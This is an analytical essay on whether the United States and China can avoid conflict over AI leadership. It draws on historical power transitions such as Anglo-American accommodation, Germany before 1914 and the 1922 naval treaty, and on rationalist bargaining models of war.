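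Britain did eventually lose its naval superiority. Schake describes British officials worrying after the First World War that the Americans could outbuild them, and within a few years Britain had accepted naval equality by treaty. Britain lost its lead mainly because the American economy had grown much larger than its own, not because of the concessions of 1895 to 1903. That growth would have happened whoever controlled Panama.

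British investors helped pay for American railways because they wanted a good return, and no cabinet had to decide whether the money was a strategic concession. The US government now makes that kind of decision when it licenses AI chips for China. The British case therefore offers little evidence on whether a leading power can safely supply a rival with the means to overtake it.

The British precedent is a better guide to concessions of standing and influence than to concessions of computing power. Washington could give China a larger part in writing the rules for AI, or accept more Chinese influence in East Asia, and keep its own lead in computing power. This would be close to what Britain did. But AI has no equivalent of the Western Hemisphere, a region where one side can lead without threatening the other. A Chinese model that can break into computer networks can do so in the United States.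 The most important regional dispute, over Taiwan, also affects the source of AI power, because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Britain's disputes over Venezuela and the Yukon involved nothing nearly as important to the Royal Navy.

### The same conditions in 2026

Neither Kupchan nor Schake, the two main authorities on the case, expects the United States and China to repeat it. Kupchan wrote in 2010 that a rapprochement between them was not futile, but was unlikely to come "as easily and extend as fully" as the British one. He also told the Carnegie Council that the West would have to compromise over the rules and not just invite newcomers to follow its own. Schake told the Henry Jackson Society that she "wouldn't bet" on a peaceful Chinese rise, because the United States and China have no sense of sameness to help them compromise. She also said that the United States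 should stop China from rewriting the rules.

Schake added that China does not accept the American argument that China should be a responsible stakeholder, a country that helps uphold the order it benefits from. She said the Americans had not accepted the same argument when Britain made it to them. This weakens her case a little, because the two countries stayed at peace even though the Americans kept rejecting British rules.

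Britain made concessions to the United States because it feared other powers more. This is the most important condition missing today, since Washington fears no rival more than China. People who want the American and Chinese governments to cooperate on safety hope that uncontrolled AI could take Germany's place as the common danger. It might, but that danger is harder to measure. The British could count German battleships, while experts still disagree about how likely AI is to escape control.

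Two conditions look more favourable to accommodation between the United States and China. The United States is still well ahead in computing power, so a concession now would look less like surrender than one made after China had caught up. The two governments have also begun to exchange small favours, as London and Washington did at first.

| Condition | Britain and the United States, 1895–1903 | The United States and China, 2026 |
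|---|---|---|
| A worse threat elsewhere | Germany, France and Russia, and a war in South Africa | Missing. China is the rival Washington fears most |
| Distant demands | The United States wanted to be first in its own hemisphere | Partly present. China's territorial demands are in East Asia, but American allies live there, and AI is not confined to a region |
| Concessions that spare the leader's main strength | Britain kept its naval lead and brought ships home | Present for rule-making and standing, doubtful for chips and Taiwan |
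| Third parties that cannot refuse | Canada and Venezuela carried much of the cost | Mostly missing. Taiwan governs and arms itself, and American allies can object |
| A leader strong enough to concede without seeming beaten | Britain had the largest navy | Present for now, because of the American lead in computing power |
| Trade and finance | British money in American industry, and a shared gold standard from 1900 | Mixed. The two trade heavily but use chips and critical minerals as weapons |
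| A sense of kinship | Strong after 1898, and partly racial | Missing |
| Similar political systems | Two elected governments | Missing |
| Small favours that the other side returns | Neutrality in 1898, and again in the Boer War | Present but recent. Each side has eased some controls, and they have agreed on a channel for AI safety |
| Political room at home | British ministers acted quietly, and the Senate got in the way | Narrow in Washington, where many in Congress oppose concessions |

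## What other power transitions show

Scholars disagree about whether the British retreat was an exception. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, has found that a rising power and a ruling one usually end up at war. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, who studied some of the same countries in the same decades, have found that declining great powers usually cut their commitments and stay out of wars.

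### Two ways of counting

The *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), by Allison's team at the Belfer Center, lists 16 rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The exceptions are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, the American challenge to Britain, the Cold War, and the growth of German influence in Europe since the 1990s. The "Thucydides Trap" that Xi mentioned to Trump in Beijing is based on this record.

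*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) starts in 1870, when reliable figures for economic output begin, and identifies 18 cases of acute relative decline, meaning a lasting drop in economic ranking. According to their Belfer Center brief, the declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of these cases, and war broke out close to the change of rank in one to four. Six of the 15 retrenching states later regained their old rank.

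The starting date explains little of the gap, because five of Allison's eight rivalries since 1870 ended in war, compared with seven of the first eight.

The list of power transitions compiled by Allison's team probably includes too many wars. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team read the leading histories, noted every contest between a major rising power and a ruling one, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements between accounts. The team says this avoids the usual problem of selection bias because it looked for every case since 1500, not a sample. But historians write more about rivalries that ended in war than about peaceful overtakings, so the team's sources were probably skewed towards war.

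MacDonald and Parent's rule includes the quiet overtakings, along with some that hardly mattered. A reviewer of their later book asked, in Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018), whether Germany cares much if its economy is the world's third largest or its fifth. Losing first place is different, because the leading state sets the rules. The book cut the list to 16 cases, and the reviewer also noticed that Britain is the declining power in six of them and Germany the rising one in eight. The results may reflect British and German habits more than those of great powers in general.

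The two counts also use different criteria for war. Allison's team includes any conflict between the rivals that killed at least 1,000 people in a year, however long the rivalry lasted. The Habsburg-Ottoman rivalry, for example, produced wars from 1526 to 1699. MacDonald and Parent count only wars that began near the change of rank. Rivalries that lasted for generations therefore had many more chances to include a war under Allison's criteria.

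Neither side has a satisfactory measure of power. Allison's team admits that no agreed measure exists and relies on historians' judgement. The Strategy Bridge's *Destined for Competition* objects that Thucydides himself paid little attention to Athens' material resources and a great deal to its alliances. MacDonald and Parent use only gross domestic product (GDP). The political scientist Kyle Haynes criticised this choice in *Decline and Retrenchment* (2012), where he and William Thompson debated the article with them. MacDonald and Parent answered that GDP is objective, that no other index of decline works across countries and periods, and that their critics accept the main argument anyway.

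Philip Zelikow, a historian who has worked for five American administrations, agrees in *Decline or Renewal?* (2019) with MacDonald and Parent's main argument but not with their defence of GDP. He points out that the data show no decline for the United States or China at any time since 1870, which leaves out China's Great Leap Forward, when tens of millions starved, and the American gloom of the 1970s. He would count the times when a country seriously debated its own decline, since leaders act on what they believe. That might triple the list of declines, and he expects it would still support MacDonald and Parent. This approach is more useful for AI because Washington and Beijing could each believe that it was falling behind.

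Others have also added cases to Allison's list and removed them. *harvard v nyu*, a recount at New York University, began with 21 cases and dropped three that it attributed to religion or dynastic quarrels. The Defense One reviewer would remove the case of Germany since the 1990s, because Britain, France and Germany all had the same American security guarantee.

Neither count is a reliable estimate of the odds of a war between the United States and China, because there have been too few contests for first place. The most relevant is the Cold War, the only one on Allison's list in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

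### When great powers pull back

MacDonald and Parent have stronger evidence about what declining states do than about whether it helps them. They find that states in decline were 26% less likely than other great powers to start a dispute. Over five years, declining states raised military spending by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for the others, and the faster a state declined, the more it cut back. Democracies and dictatorships behaved similarly.

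No state that failed to retrench recovered its rank, but there may have been only three such states. Even if each had the same 40% chance of recovery as the retrenching states, all three would have failed about one time in five. Some states may also have been able to retrench because they faced little threat.

Even a good record of recovery would not satisfy everyone in Washington. Cato Unbound's *Maintaining America's Position Is the Real Goal* (2018), part of a debate with Allison, treats a transfer of power to China as a failure even if it is peaceful. By that standard, the nine retrenching states that never regained their rank also failed.

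Haynes (2012) concluded in *Decline and Devotion* that declining powers leave a region only when they can hand it to a suitable successor, meaning a state that sees the same threats and is strong enough to keep order. Parent, who had been on the other side of the earlier argument, had some qualms about the details but called the theory "real progress" in his reply, *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*.

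If Haynes is right, most retrenchment is not accommodation. Britain was lucky in the Caribbean because the United States, which was pushing it out, was also a state it could trust to manage the region. In East Asia, MacDonald and Parent expect the United States to pass its responsibilities to Japan and India. That would save Washington money and might be wise, but it would strengthen China's neighbours without conceding anything to China.

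American officials often warn that a rival will fill any space the United States leaves. Graefrath (2024), in *The false peril of great power retrenchment*, thinks they watch the wrong thing. What invites a rival in is the collapse of a great power's authority, meaning its ability to get its way in a place and the willingness of people there to go along with it. Soldiers can leave without that happening. Moritz Graefrath therefore separates withdrawals by how much leaves and whether economic and diplomatic support goes too:

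| | Military withdrawal only | Economic and diplomatic support shrinks too |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Cutting back: the United States in South Korea, 1970s | Downsizing: the United States in Western Europe, 1990s |
| Complete | Delegating: the Soviet Union in Romania, 1950s | Abandoning: Britain in India, 1947–48 |

Rivals regularly gain an opening only when a great power abandons a place, and even then the local population may resist a new power. The United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea but promised to defend the country and sent more military aid. It cut its forces in Western Europe from about 312,000 in the late 1980s to 109,000 a decade later and still led NATO. When Soviet troops left Romania in 1958, American officials thought it hardly mattered, because the Romanian government still took direction from the Soviet Union.

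Graefrath chose three successes and presents them as a first test of whether the idea is plausible. The Romanian case looks less clearly successful a few years later. By the 1960s Romania was following its own foreign policy, and in 1968 it refused to help invade Czechoslovakia, though it stayed in the Soviet alliance and the West did not acquire it. In all three cases, the departing power could have sent its troops back, whereas Washington could not take back what Chinese laboratories had learned from American chips.

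### What rising powers do to declining ones

A declining power also has to guess how the other side will use its new strength. Joshua Shifrinson, a political scientist, thinks the answer depends on whether the rising state has other enemies. Shifrinson (2020), in *Partnership or Predation?*, argues that a rising state will generally support a declining one that can help it against another great power, and will otherwise prey on it. The declining state's armed forces determine how hard it pushes. Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, the introduction to a roundtable on Shifrinson's book, describes the four strategies that result:

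| | The declining state has strong forces | The declining state has weak forces |
|---|---|---|
| It is useful against other powers | Bolstering: limited, occasional help | Strengthening: costly, sustained help |
| It is not useful | Weakening: slow erosion of its position | Relegation: a quick push out of the great-power ranks |

Shifrinson tested the theory on Britain after 1945 and the Soviet Union in its last years. The British case fits it well. Britain was nearly bankrupt after the Second World War, and at first the United States gave it only modest help. In early 1947 Britain's economy almost collapsed and it began pulling its forces out of the Mediterranean, which left an opening for the Soviet Union. Washington then gave Britain $3.2 billion of the $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid, let the British government help shape the terms, and took on the defence of Western Europe.

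More surprisingly, Shifrinson argues that Stalin supported Britain too, until late 1947. Soviet diplomats had written in 1944 and 1945 that the Americans and British would become rivals, which would have made Britain useful to Moscow. Deborah Larson doubts this because during the same period Stalin was demanding a base on the Turkish Straits and control of one of Italy's former African colonies, which both threatened Britain's position in the Mediterranean. Stalin did refuse to help Greek communists against a British-backed government, but Larson thinks he wanted Britain to leave him alone in Poland in return.

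In Shifrinson's account, the Reagan administration was careful not to push the Soviet Union too hard because the Soviet army was still formidable. After the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989 and the Soviet position in Eastern Europe collapsed, President George H. W. Bush pressed for a united Germany inside NATO, blocked proposals for a new European security system, and turned down Mikhail Gorbachev's request for a loan of $15–20 billion. Bush eased off in 1991, when the Soviet Union was close to breaking up and Washington began to worry about who would control its nuclear weapons.

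Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who both worked for Bush at the National Security Council, remember it differently. They say Bush and the secretary of state, James Baker, wanted Gorbachev to succeed, and that crowds in the two Germanies set the pace. They have a reason to describe their own work kindly, but Shifrinson's evidence is also limited because much of it comes from memoranda by officials below the president. Moscow lost Eastern Europe within about a year, whatever Bush intended.

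Soviet nuclear weapons protected the country from invasion and probably helped make Washington cautious in 1991, but they could not hold an alliance together and so did not prevent that loss. Jeffrey Taliaferro, another contributor to Larson's roundtable, adds that a state pushed out of the great-power ranks does not necessarily stay out. He traces some of Russia's later hostility, including its interference in Ukraine, to resentment of how the Cold War ended. Larson thinks respect and a share in leadership would have reduced that resentment with little sacrifice.

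The theory is discouraging whether the United States declines or pulls further ahead. China has no more dangerous rival than the United States, so it has no reason to prop up a declining America, and American forces are strong enough that the likely result is a slow erosion of American power. If AI instead puts the United States further ahead, Washington would have no great power to use China against, since Russia, the obvious candidate, is much weaker. Beijing could then expect to be treated as Gorbachev was in 1990.

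All of this is hard to recognise while it is happening. Larson points out that a state seeking higher standing and a state trying to undermine its rival may do the same things, and that Washington is having trouble telling which of the two China is.

### Rivals whose rise is stalling

In *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem*, Hal Brands and Michael Beckley (2021) think the danger comes from China's decline rather than its growth. The dangerous challenger is one that has risen fast, wants much more, and sees its opportunities shrinking, either because its economy has slowed or because it has frightened its neighbours into an alliance. This is close to Copeland's theory, but Brands and Beckley put more weight on trouble at home, where a government that can no longer offer rising incomes may turn to nationalism and conquest.

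In their account, Japan helped build a cooperative order in Asia until its growth fell from 6.1% a year between 1904 and 1919 to 1.8% in the 1920s, and it turned to conquest after the Depression closed its export markets. Their examples also include Russia's occupation of Manchuria during a slump at the start of the twentieth century and its invasions of its neighbours after 2008.

They thought China looked like the next case. Its official growth rate fell from 14% in 2007 to 6% in 2019, and it will lose about 200 million working-age people between 2020 and 2050. Meanwhile, the United States was restricting China's access to technology, and several of its neighbours were arming.

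In the theory of peaking powers, a peaking power is a state that grew very fast and then suffered a severe, prolonged slowdown. But Germany, whose economy was still growing in 1914, qualifies mainly because hostile powers surrounded it. A definition that includes both slowdowns and encirclement will fit most countries that started wars.

They also list the United States of the 1890s, which turned to what they call belligerence and imperial expansion after its long boom ended. Britain accommodated this rival. If they have classified it correctly, the best example of successful accommodation involved the kind of challenger they consider most dangerous, although what the Americans wanted was far from London.

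China has responded to decline with both aggression and conciliation. Zelikow recalls that it broke with Moscow and attacked India when it was losing ground during the Great Leap Forward, but made peace with the United States after the disasters of the Cultural Revolution. Predicting how a country will respond to decline seems to require knowing who leads it and what alternatives they see.

Beijing has shown more patience in the five years since Brands and Beckley wrote than they feared, most recently over the November chip rule, but five years is too short a period to refute them. Their argument may also matter more for AI than for GDP, because a Chinese government that believed Aschenbrenner's forecast would see its chances shrinking even if the rest of its economy was doing well.

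### Germany before 1914

Britain did not object to Germany becoming rich. Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from about 5% in 1860 to 15% in 1913, passing Britain's, and the two countries kept trading. Britain was also willing to make concessions to Germany like those it had made to the United States. In 1913 and 1914 the British and German governments drafted agreements on the future of Portugal's African colonies and on a German railway to Baghdad.

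Germany's naval build-up damaged its relations with Britain before the First World War. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme from the 1890s, believed that a fleet too large for Britain to fight without serious risk would make Britain treat Germany with respect. By 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, was convinced that Germany was building for a war with Britain. As the historian Margaret MacMillan puts it in Allison's Belfer Center file, the race was meant to force Britain to be friendly but instead persuaded it to outbuild Germany and move closer to France and Russia. By 1914 the British were promising to build two battleships for every German one.

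Britain tried to negotiate limits on its naval race with Germany. In 1912 it sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin, but Germany would slow its shipbuilding only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a continental war. Such a promise could have let Germany defeat France and control the coast opposite England. Winston Churchill's proposal that both countries stop building battleships for a year also failed. Britain could concede colonies to Germany, as it had conceded the canal to the United States, but a promise of neutrality bore more directly on its own security.

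The First World War began further east. After losing a war to Japan in 1905, Russia did everything MacDonald and Parent would recommend. It gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled its quarrels with Britain and rebuilt its economy and army. German planners expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs three to one in 1917, and French money was paying for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks instead of the six the planners had counted on. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted to fight "while we still stand a chance of victory".

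Russia's retrenchment worked, and its success alarmed Germany and made Russia bolder. Zelikow does not think the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was planning a preventive war in July 1914. But on the evening after he promised Austria-Hungary his support against Serbia, Bethmann Hollweg talked to an aide about how fast Russian power was growing. Russian ministers had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another since 1908, and now that they felt strong again, they were no longer willing to.

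### The naval treaty of 1922

Britain made its next large concession to the United States by treaty, and this time a rising Japan also had to sign.

During the First World War, Congress voted for a navy to match any in the world. Britain could not afford to compete, since it owed the Americans more than $4 billion. It had traditionally kept as many battleships as the next two navies combined, though the Admiralty had quietly excluded the United States from that count years before. When Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by naming the ships each navy should scrap, the British accepted naval equality with the United States.

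The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start building new ones for ten years.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would give way. Japan also had good reason to sign, because the navy was taking close to a third of the government's budget and the country could not win a building race against the United States. In return, the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications at their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. A fleet 60% the size of America's was enough for Japan to dominate waters that the Americans could reach only by crossing an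 ocean.

Naval equality between the United States and Britain lasted, although the two countries quarrelled over cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number, and a 1927 conference on them failed. The United States then took years to build even the ships the rules allowed. Britain could accept an equal American fleet because it no longer expected to fight the United States.

Many Japanese naval officers had opposed their country's lower ratio from the start, and they were furious when a second treaty in 1930 extended limits to smaller warships. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the new treaty through, and he died the following year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The same officers had lost the argument in 1922, when trade was good and cooperation seemed beneficial,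 so the ratio alone does not explain Japan's withdrawal. They began to win the argument because of the economic slump that Brands and Beckley describe.

In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, cut off the supply to stop Japanese expansion. Dean Acheson, later secretary of state, admitted that Washington had understood what Japan wanted but not how much it would risk. Supporters of US controls on chip exports to China can fairly argue that these are less severe, because China makes some chips of its own and a laboratory short of chips can still train models, though more slowly, while a fleet cannot sail without oil. But Japan attacked Pearl Harbor knowing it was much the weaker country, because it thought waiting would make things worse.

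The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice from any country that wanted to leave. This gave the others useful warning because a battleship took about three years to build and was hard to hide, although Japan later concealed the size of its largest ones. If AI can improve itself as fast as some forecasters expect, a government that left a similar treaty on AI could be far ahead within months, and its rivals might not see the buildup begin.

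## Why shifts in power can wreck a bargain

Japan lost far more in the Pacific War than it would have lost by accepting American terms in 1941. Many wars look like this afterwards, so why do governments that can foresee the costs not settle first? One reason is that if one side is about to become much stronger, the other may doubt that it will keep to a settlement, and may prefer a risky war now to a good deal that it expects not to last. This problem helps to show when a concession can keep the peace and when no concession is large enough.

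### Why a better deal exists

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because fighting destroys lives and property, the two sides together end up with less than they had, whatever the winner takes. Both would have done better to agree on the likely result beforehand, even if each thought the war worth fighting. Fearon therefore thinks the usual explanations for war are incomplete. The lack of a world government, the hope of gain and the fear of a growing rival can all make a state willing to fight, but they don't explain why it can't find a deal it prefers to war.

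*Rationalist Theories of War*, a set of lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), explains the bargain with simple arithmetic. Two countries, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory, and the winner of a war takes all of it. Suppose A would win four times out of five, and war would cost each side a tenth of the prize. A can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, and B can expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Those add up to 0.8, so peace leaves them another 0.2 to share, and both prefer any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 to war. If p is A's chance of winning, and cA and cB are the costs of war to each side, this bargaining range runs from p − cA to p + cB, and it exists whenever war costs anything. Even a country that is sure to lose can keep something, because its opponent will accept a little less than everything to avoid the fight.

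Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a state content with things as they are should always buy off a dissatisfied rival, however much that takes, as long as the balance of power is stable and both sides know what it is. The state has to give the rival only what the rival could expect from war, and it keeps everything the war would have destroyed, so accommodation would never fail under these conditions.

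Powell thinks uncertainty about a rival's aims fails to explain some important cases, including Britain in 1939. British leaders became surer of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, this would have made a settlement easier, but they became less willing to concede. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told Neville Chamberlain that he could find no way to accommodate Hitler if Germany was set on taking territory to its east.

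Fearon finds two convincing reasons why sensible governments might fail to reach a deal. One is that governments know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and they gain by exaggerating or hiding it. In 1904 Japan could not convince Russia that its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A government with an AI system that could disable a rival's air defences would be in the same position, since proving it would help the rival fix the weakness. The other reason is the commitment problem, which remains even if each side knows everything about the other.

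### Two rounds of bargaining

To show how the commitment problem works, Slantchev lets the two countries divide the prize twice, once today and once tomorrow. If they fight on either day, the winner keeps the prize for good. A is the declining power. The calculation needs four quantities:

- pH is A's chance of winning a war today, while it is strong.
- pL is A's lower chance of winning a war tomorrow.
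- cA is the cost of a war to A, as a fraction of one day's prize.
- cB is the cost of a war to B, measured the same way.

If A fights today, it wins with probability pH and then enjoys the prize twice, so it can expect 2pH − cA.

If A waits, it will have to bargain tomorrow from a weaker position. B will then concede no more than pL + cB, because beyond that B would rather fight. Today B can offer A the whole prize, worth 1, but it has nothing else to give. The most A can hope for from peace is therefore 1 + pL + cB. A will fight, whatever B offers, if

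2pH − cA > 1 + pL + cB

which rearranges to

pH + (pH − pL) > 1 + cA + cB

The left side is A's present strength plus the amount by which it will fall, and the right side is the whole of today's prize plus the total cost of a war.

| Case | pH | pL | Cost to each side | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall, cheap war | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | War |
| Smaller fall, cheap war | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.2 | A deal exists |
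| Large fall, costly war | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | A deal exists |

In the case that leads to war, fighting is worth 1.5 to A, and peace is worth at most 1.4 even if B hands over everything today. B would like to promise more, because war would leave it with only 0.3. If B also promised A 0.6 of tomorrow's prize, A would get 1.6 in all and B would get 0.4, so both would be better off than in a war. But by tomorrow B will be strong enough to expect 0.6 from fighting, while the promise would leave it only 0.4, so it will want to break the promise. Both sides know this today. Slantchev points out that B sincerely wants to bind itself but cannot, because no court or police force can hold a state to its word.

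When A's chance of winning falls only to 0.55, a deal exists as long as A gets at least 0.85 of the prize today. In the model, the rising power keeps the peace by making concessions while it is still weak, and the leader makes concessions in return only later. Most people who want Washington to make room for China instead imagine the concessions going from the leader to the challenger.

### The fear of a bad peace

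In this argument, the declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects its rival to attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a hard bargain with Americans for years. So even if Beijing or Washington convinced the other that it would never start a war, the other could still have a reason to attack.

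A shift in power can wreck a bargain even when the rising rival is not wicked or ambitious. Fearon applies this argument to Russia before 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Once Russia was stronger, it would have drifted into a more aggressive policy whatever its original intentions, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and fear of the future mainly made them more willing to risk that it would not.

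Many Americans who support a US lead in AI point to the character of the Chinese government. In Fearon's model, a trustworthy government has the same difficulty committing to a bargain as an untrustworthy one, because its incentives change with its power. Even Chinese leaders who thought well of American democracy could expect the United States to demand more if it gained a huge lead in AI.

Powell shows that the same mechanism explains other wars. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that waits may suddenly lose power, as a declining state does. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a fair gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose a state would win 70% of the time by attacking and 40% of the time by waiting to be attacked. If the two sides' combined losses from war equal 20% of the prize's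 value, no split of the prize is safe, because the 30-point gap is larger. Bargains over things that bring power, such as strategic territory or AI chips, can also fail because one side may suddenly lose power. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to cause war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated it, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack. The advantage probably does more harm by shrinking the range of safe deals.

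Fearon sees two ways to avoid war. A rising state can limit its own growth or hand some of its new strength to its rival. European powers did something like this when a state that gained territory let its rivals take compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. Alternatively, the declining state could commit itself to fight later rather than give in to new demands. Its bargaining position would then not weaken, so it would have no need to attack now. But this commitment is as hard to believe as the rising state's promise, because when the time comes the weaker side will prefer to give in.

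### What a nuclear war does to the sums

The left side of the condition reaches its maximum of 2 when A is sure to win today and sure to lose tomorrow. If the two countries' costs of war add up to 1 or more, war would cost them at least as much as the future is worth. The right side is then at least 2, so no shift in power, however large, makes war unavoidable.

The harm to the United States and China from a nuclear war would be many times greater than anything either could gain from a dispute over trade, technology or influence. By this reasoning, neither should start an all-out war to stop the other's rise in AI. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a peaceful transition, and it does not depend on friendship or a treaty.

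The result depends on what leaders think is at stake, because the model measures the costs of war against the value of the prize. A government that thought its rival's superintelligence would end its independence might value the prize as highly as its own survival. Nuclear war would still be terrible, but its costs would no longer be many times the value of the prize.

AI could also make war less damaging for an attacker if it could destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that nobody could test such a complicated attack in real conditions, and that the defender could spoil it in many ways, such as decoys, random movements, disconnecting its systems from networks and using other means of delivery. In his view, even a country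 with a massive AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AI will help small groups build biological or chemical weapons.

Nuclear weapons are better protection against a war over AI than against a limited attack such as sabotage. The political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes preventive wars from limited preventive strikes. He thinks a fairly small shift in power is most likely to provoke either one when it would take the rival across an important military threshold, above all the nuclear one. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without starting a wider war. A government might expect a cyberattack on a data centre to carry as little risk, particularly if it thought the victim was too afraid of nuclear war to escalate. The attacker would gain less than it would from winning one of the model's wars, though, because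 those settle the contest and a limited strike only delays the rival.

The basic model leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. Powell describes a state that goes to war because removing its rival's threat would cost less in the long run than deterring the rival year after year. This motive is probably weaker in AI than it was in the battleship era, because data centres earn money in peacetime.

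### Slow shifts and uncertain ones

Krainin (2015) finds that even a fairly slow shift in power can cause war if it persists, though the war may come only after some delay. The declining power would suffer the losses of a war once, but continued decline would leave it worse off in every round that follows. The two-round model doesn't capture this, since a fall of a few points in A's chance of winning never satisfies its condition for war.

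Suppose there are ten rounds, A's chance of winning starts at 0.8 and falls by only 0.05 each round, and war costs each side 0.15. Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.15 = 7.85 to A. If A waits for three rounds and B gives it the whole prize each time, A gets 3. Over the remaining seven rounds it can hope for at most 0.65 × 7 + 0.15 = 4.7. The total of 7.7 is less than 7.85, so A attacks. Costs also protect less against war than in the two-round model. With ten rounds, they would rule out war for every possible shift only if they totaled at least nine rounds' worth of the prize. A nuclear war between the United States and China would probably still reach that threshold, but a conventional war might not.

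Fearon's own version has no last round. Let p1 be the rising power's chance of winning now, p2 its higher chance from the next round on, and c the declining power's cost of war. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that both states give to the next round compared with this one. The declining power attacks if

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

If the rising power's chance of winning goes from 0.2 to 0.7 and c is 0.1, war follows whenever δ is above about 0.35. The states therefore fight only if they care enough about the future. This reverses the usual lesson that people cooperate better when they expect to deal with each other for a long time.

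Doubt about whether the shift will happen can make peace more likely. In the table's case with a large fall and small losses from war, suppose A thinks its chance of winning might drop to 0.3 but will otherwise stay at 0.8. Attacking is then better for A only if it thinks the drop is more than 80% likely. Forecasts about AI are rarely that certain, so a government that is merely worried about a rival's progress has good reason to wait.

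Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, expects uncertainty to do more harm. She thinks the most dangerous time will be a long period before AGI arrives, when each government has to guess at the other's capabilities and intentions. A faster and more open race, in her view, might be safer. The model supports her if the two sides expect different shifts in power. In the case where A's chance of winning falls to 0.55, A needs at least 0.85 of the prize today. If B does not expect any shift, it may think 0.8 is fair, since that is A's present chance of winning. A will reject the offer and fight, although they could have reached a deal if they had agreed about the future. If American officials regard AI as ordinary technological progress and Chinese officials think it will decide the balance of power, or the reverse, the side that expects the smaller shift will offer too little.

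### Bargaining games in the laboratory

Several researchers have turned to experiments with paid volunteers because historians can't rerun 1914 with a smaller Russian army and nobody can reliably measure how much weight leaders give to the future.

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model with a bargaining game. One player proposed how to divide a resource, and the other accepted or refused. If the second player accepted, the game continued to another round with a probability that both players knew. Refusing set off a "war", in which both paid a cost and a lottery with known odds awarded the whole resource to one of them. The proposer's odds improved after the start, so the other player was in the declining state's position. Tingley varied the chance of further rounds and found that bargaining broke down more often when that chance was higher, as the model predicts.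 The effect was clearest among players who had more experience with the game, so confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain it.

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used experimental games to separate the effect of the commitment problem from that of private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. Quek also compared the results with Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War. The results cast doubt on the idea that better communication would be enough to keep the United States and China at peace, because a hotline or a safety channel can correct a false impression but cannot make a promise binding.

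A more recent experiment supports the other half of the theory. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated wars of this kind when the rising power made a large enough offer at the first stage. Peace in the two-round formula also depends on high costs and a generous early offer.

These volunteers faced much easier decisions than a government does, since they knew the odds and stood to lose only a few dollars. The experiments show that people respond to these incentives roughly as the theory predicts, but they can't show how often real governments face such incentives.

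### Which country fears the future?

Most American arguments put the United States in A's place. Suppose Washington fears that China will draw level in AI. The United States would start from a strong position, and China would need years to build the chip factories and data centres it lacks, so the American fall would probably resemble the smaller one in the table. A deal would be possible if China made concessions in advance, for instance by easing its military pressure on Taiwan or accepting limits on its military use of AI. Washington can also try to slow its decline with export controls, an option the model leaves out because it treats the shift as fixed.

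But controls that improve America's prospects make China's worse, so Beijing may see itself as A. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to automate AI research, they would have no reason to attack in the two-round model, because a state with even odds or worse today can never satisfy the condition. With more rounds, they might. If China's chance of success is 0.4 now and will soon fall permanently to 0.1, then over ten rounds, with war costs of 0.1 for each side, an attack is worth 3.9 and peace at most 2. Success here could mean setting back the American project far enough to restore the balance, without defeating the United States.

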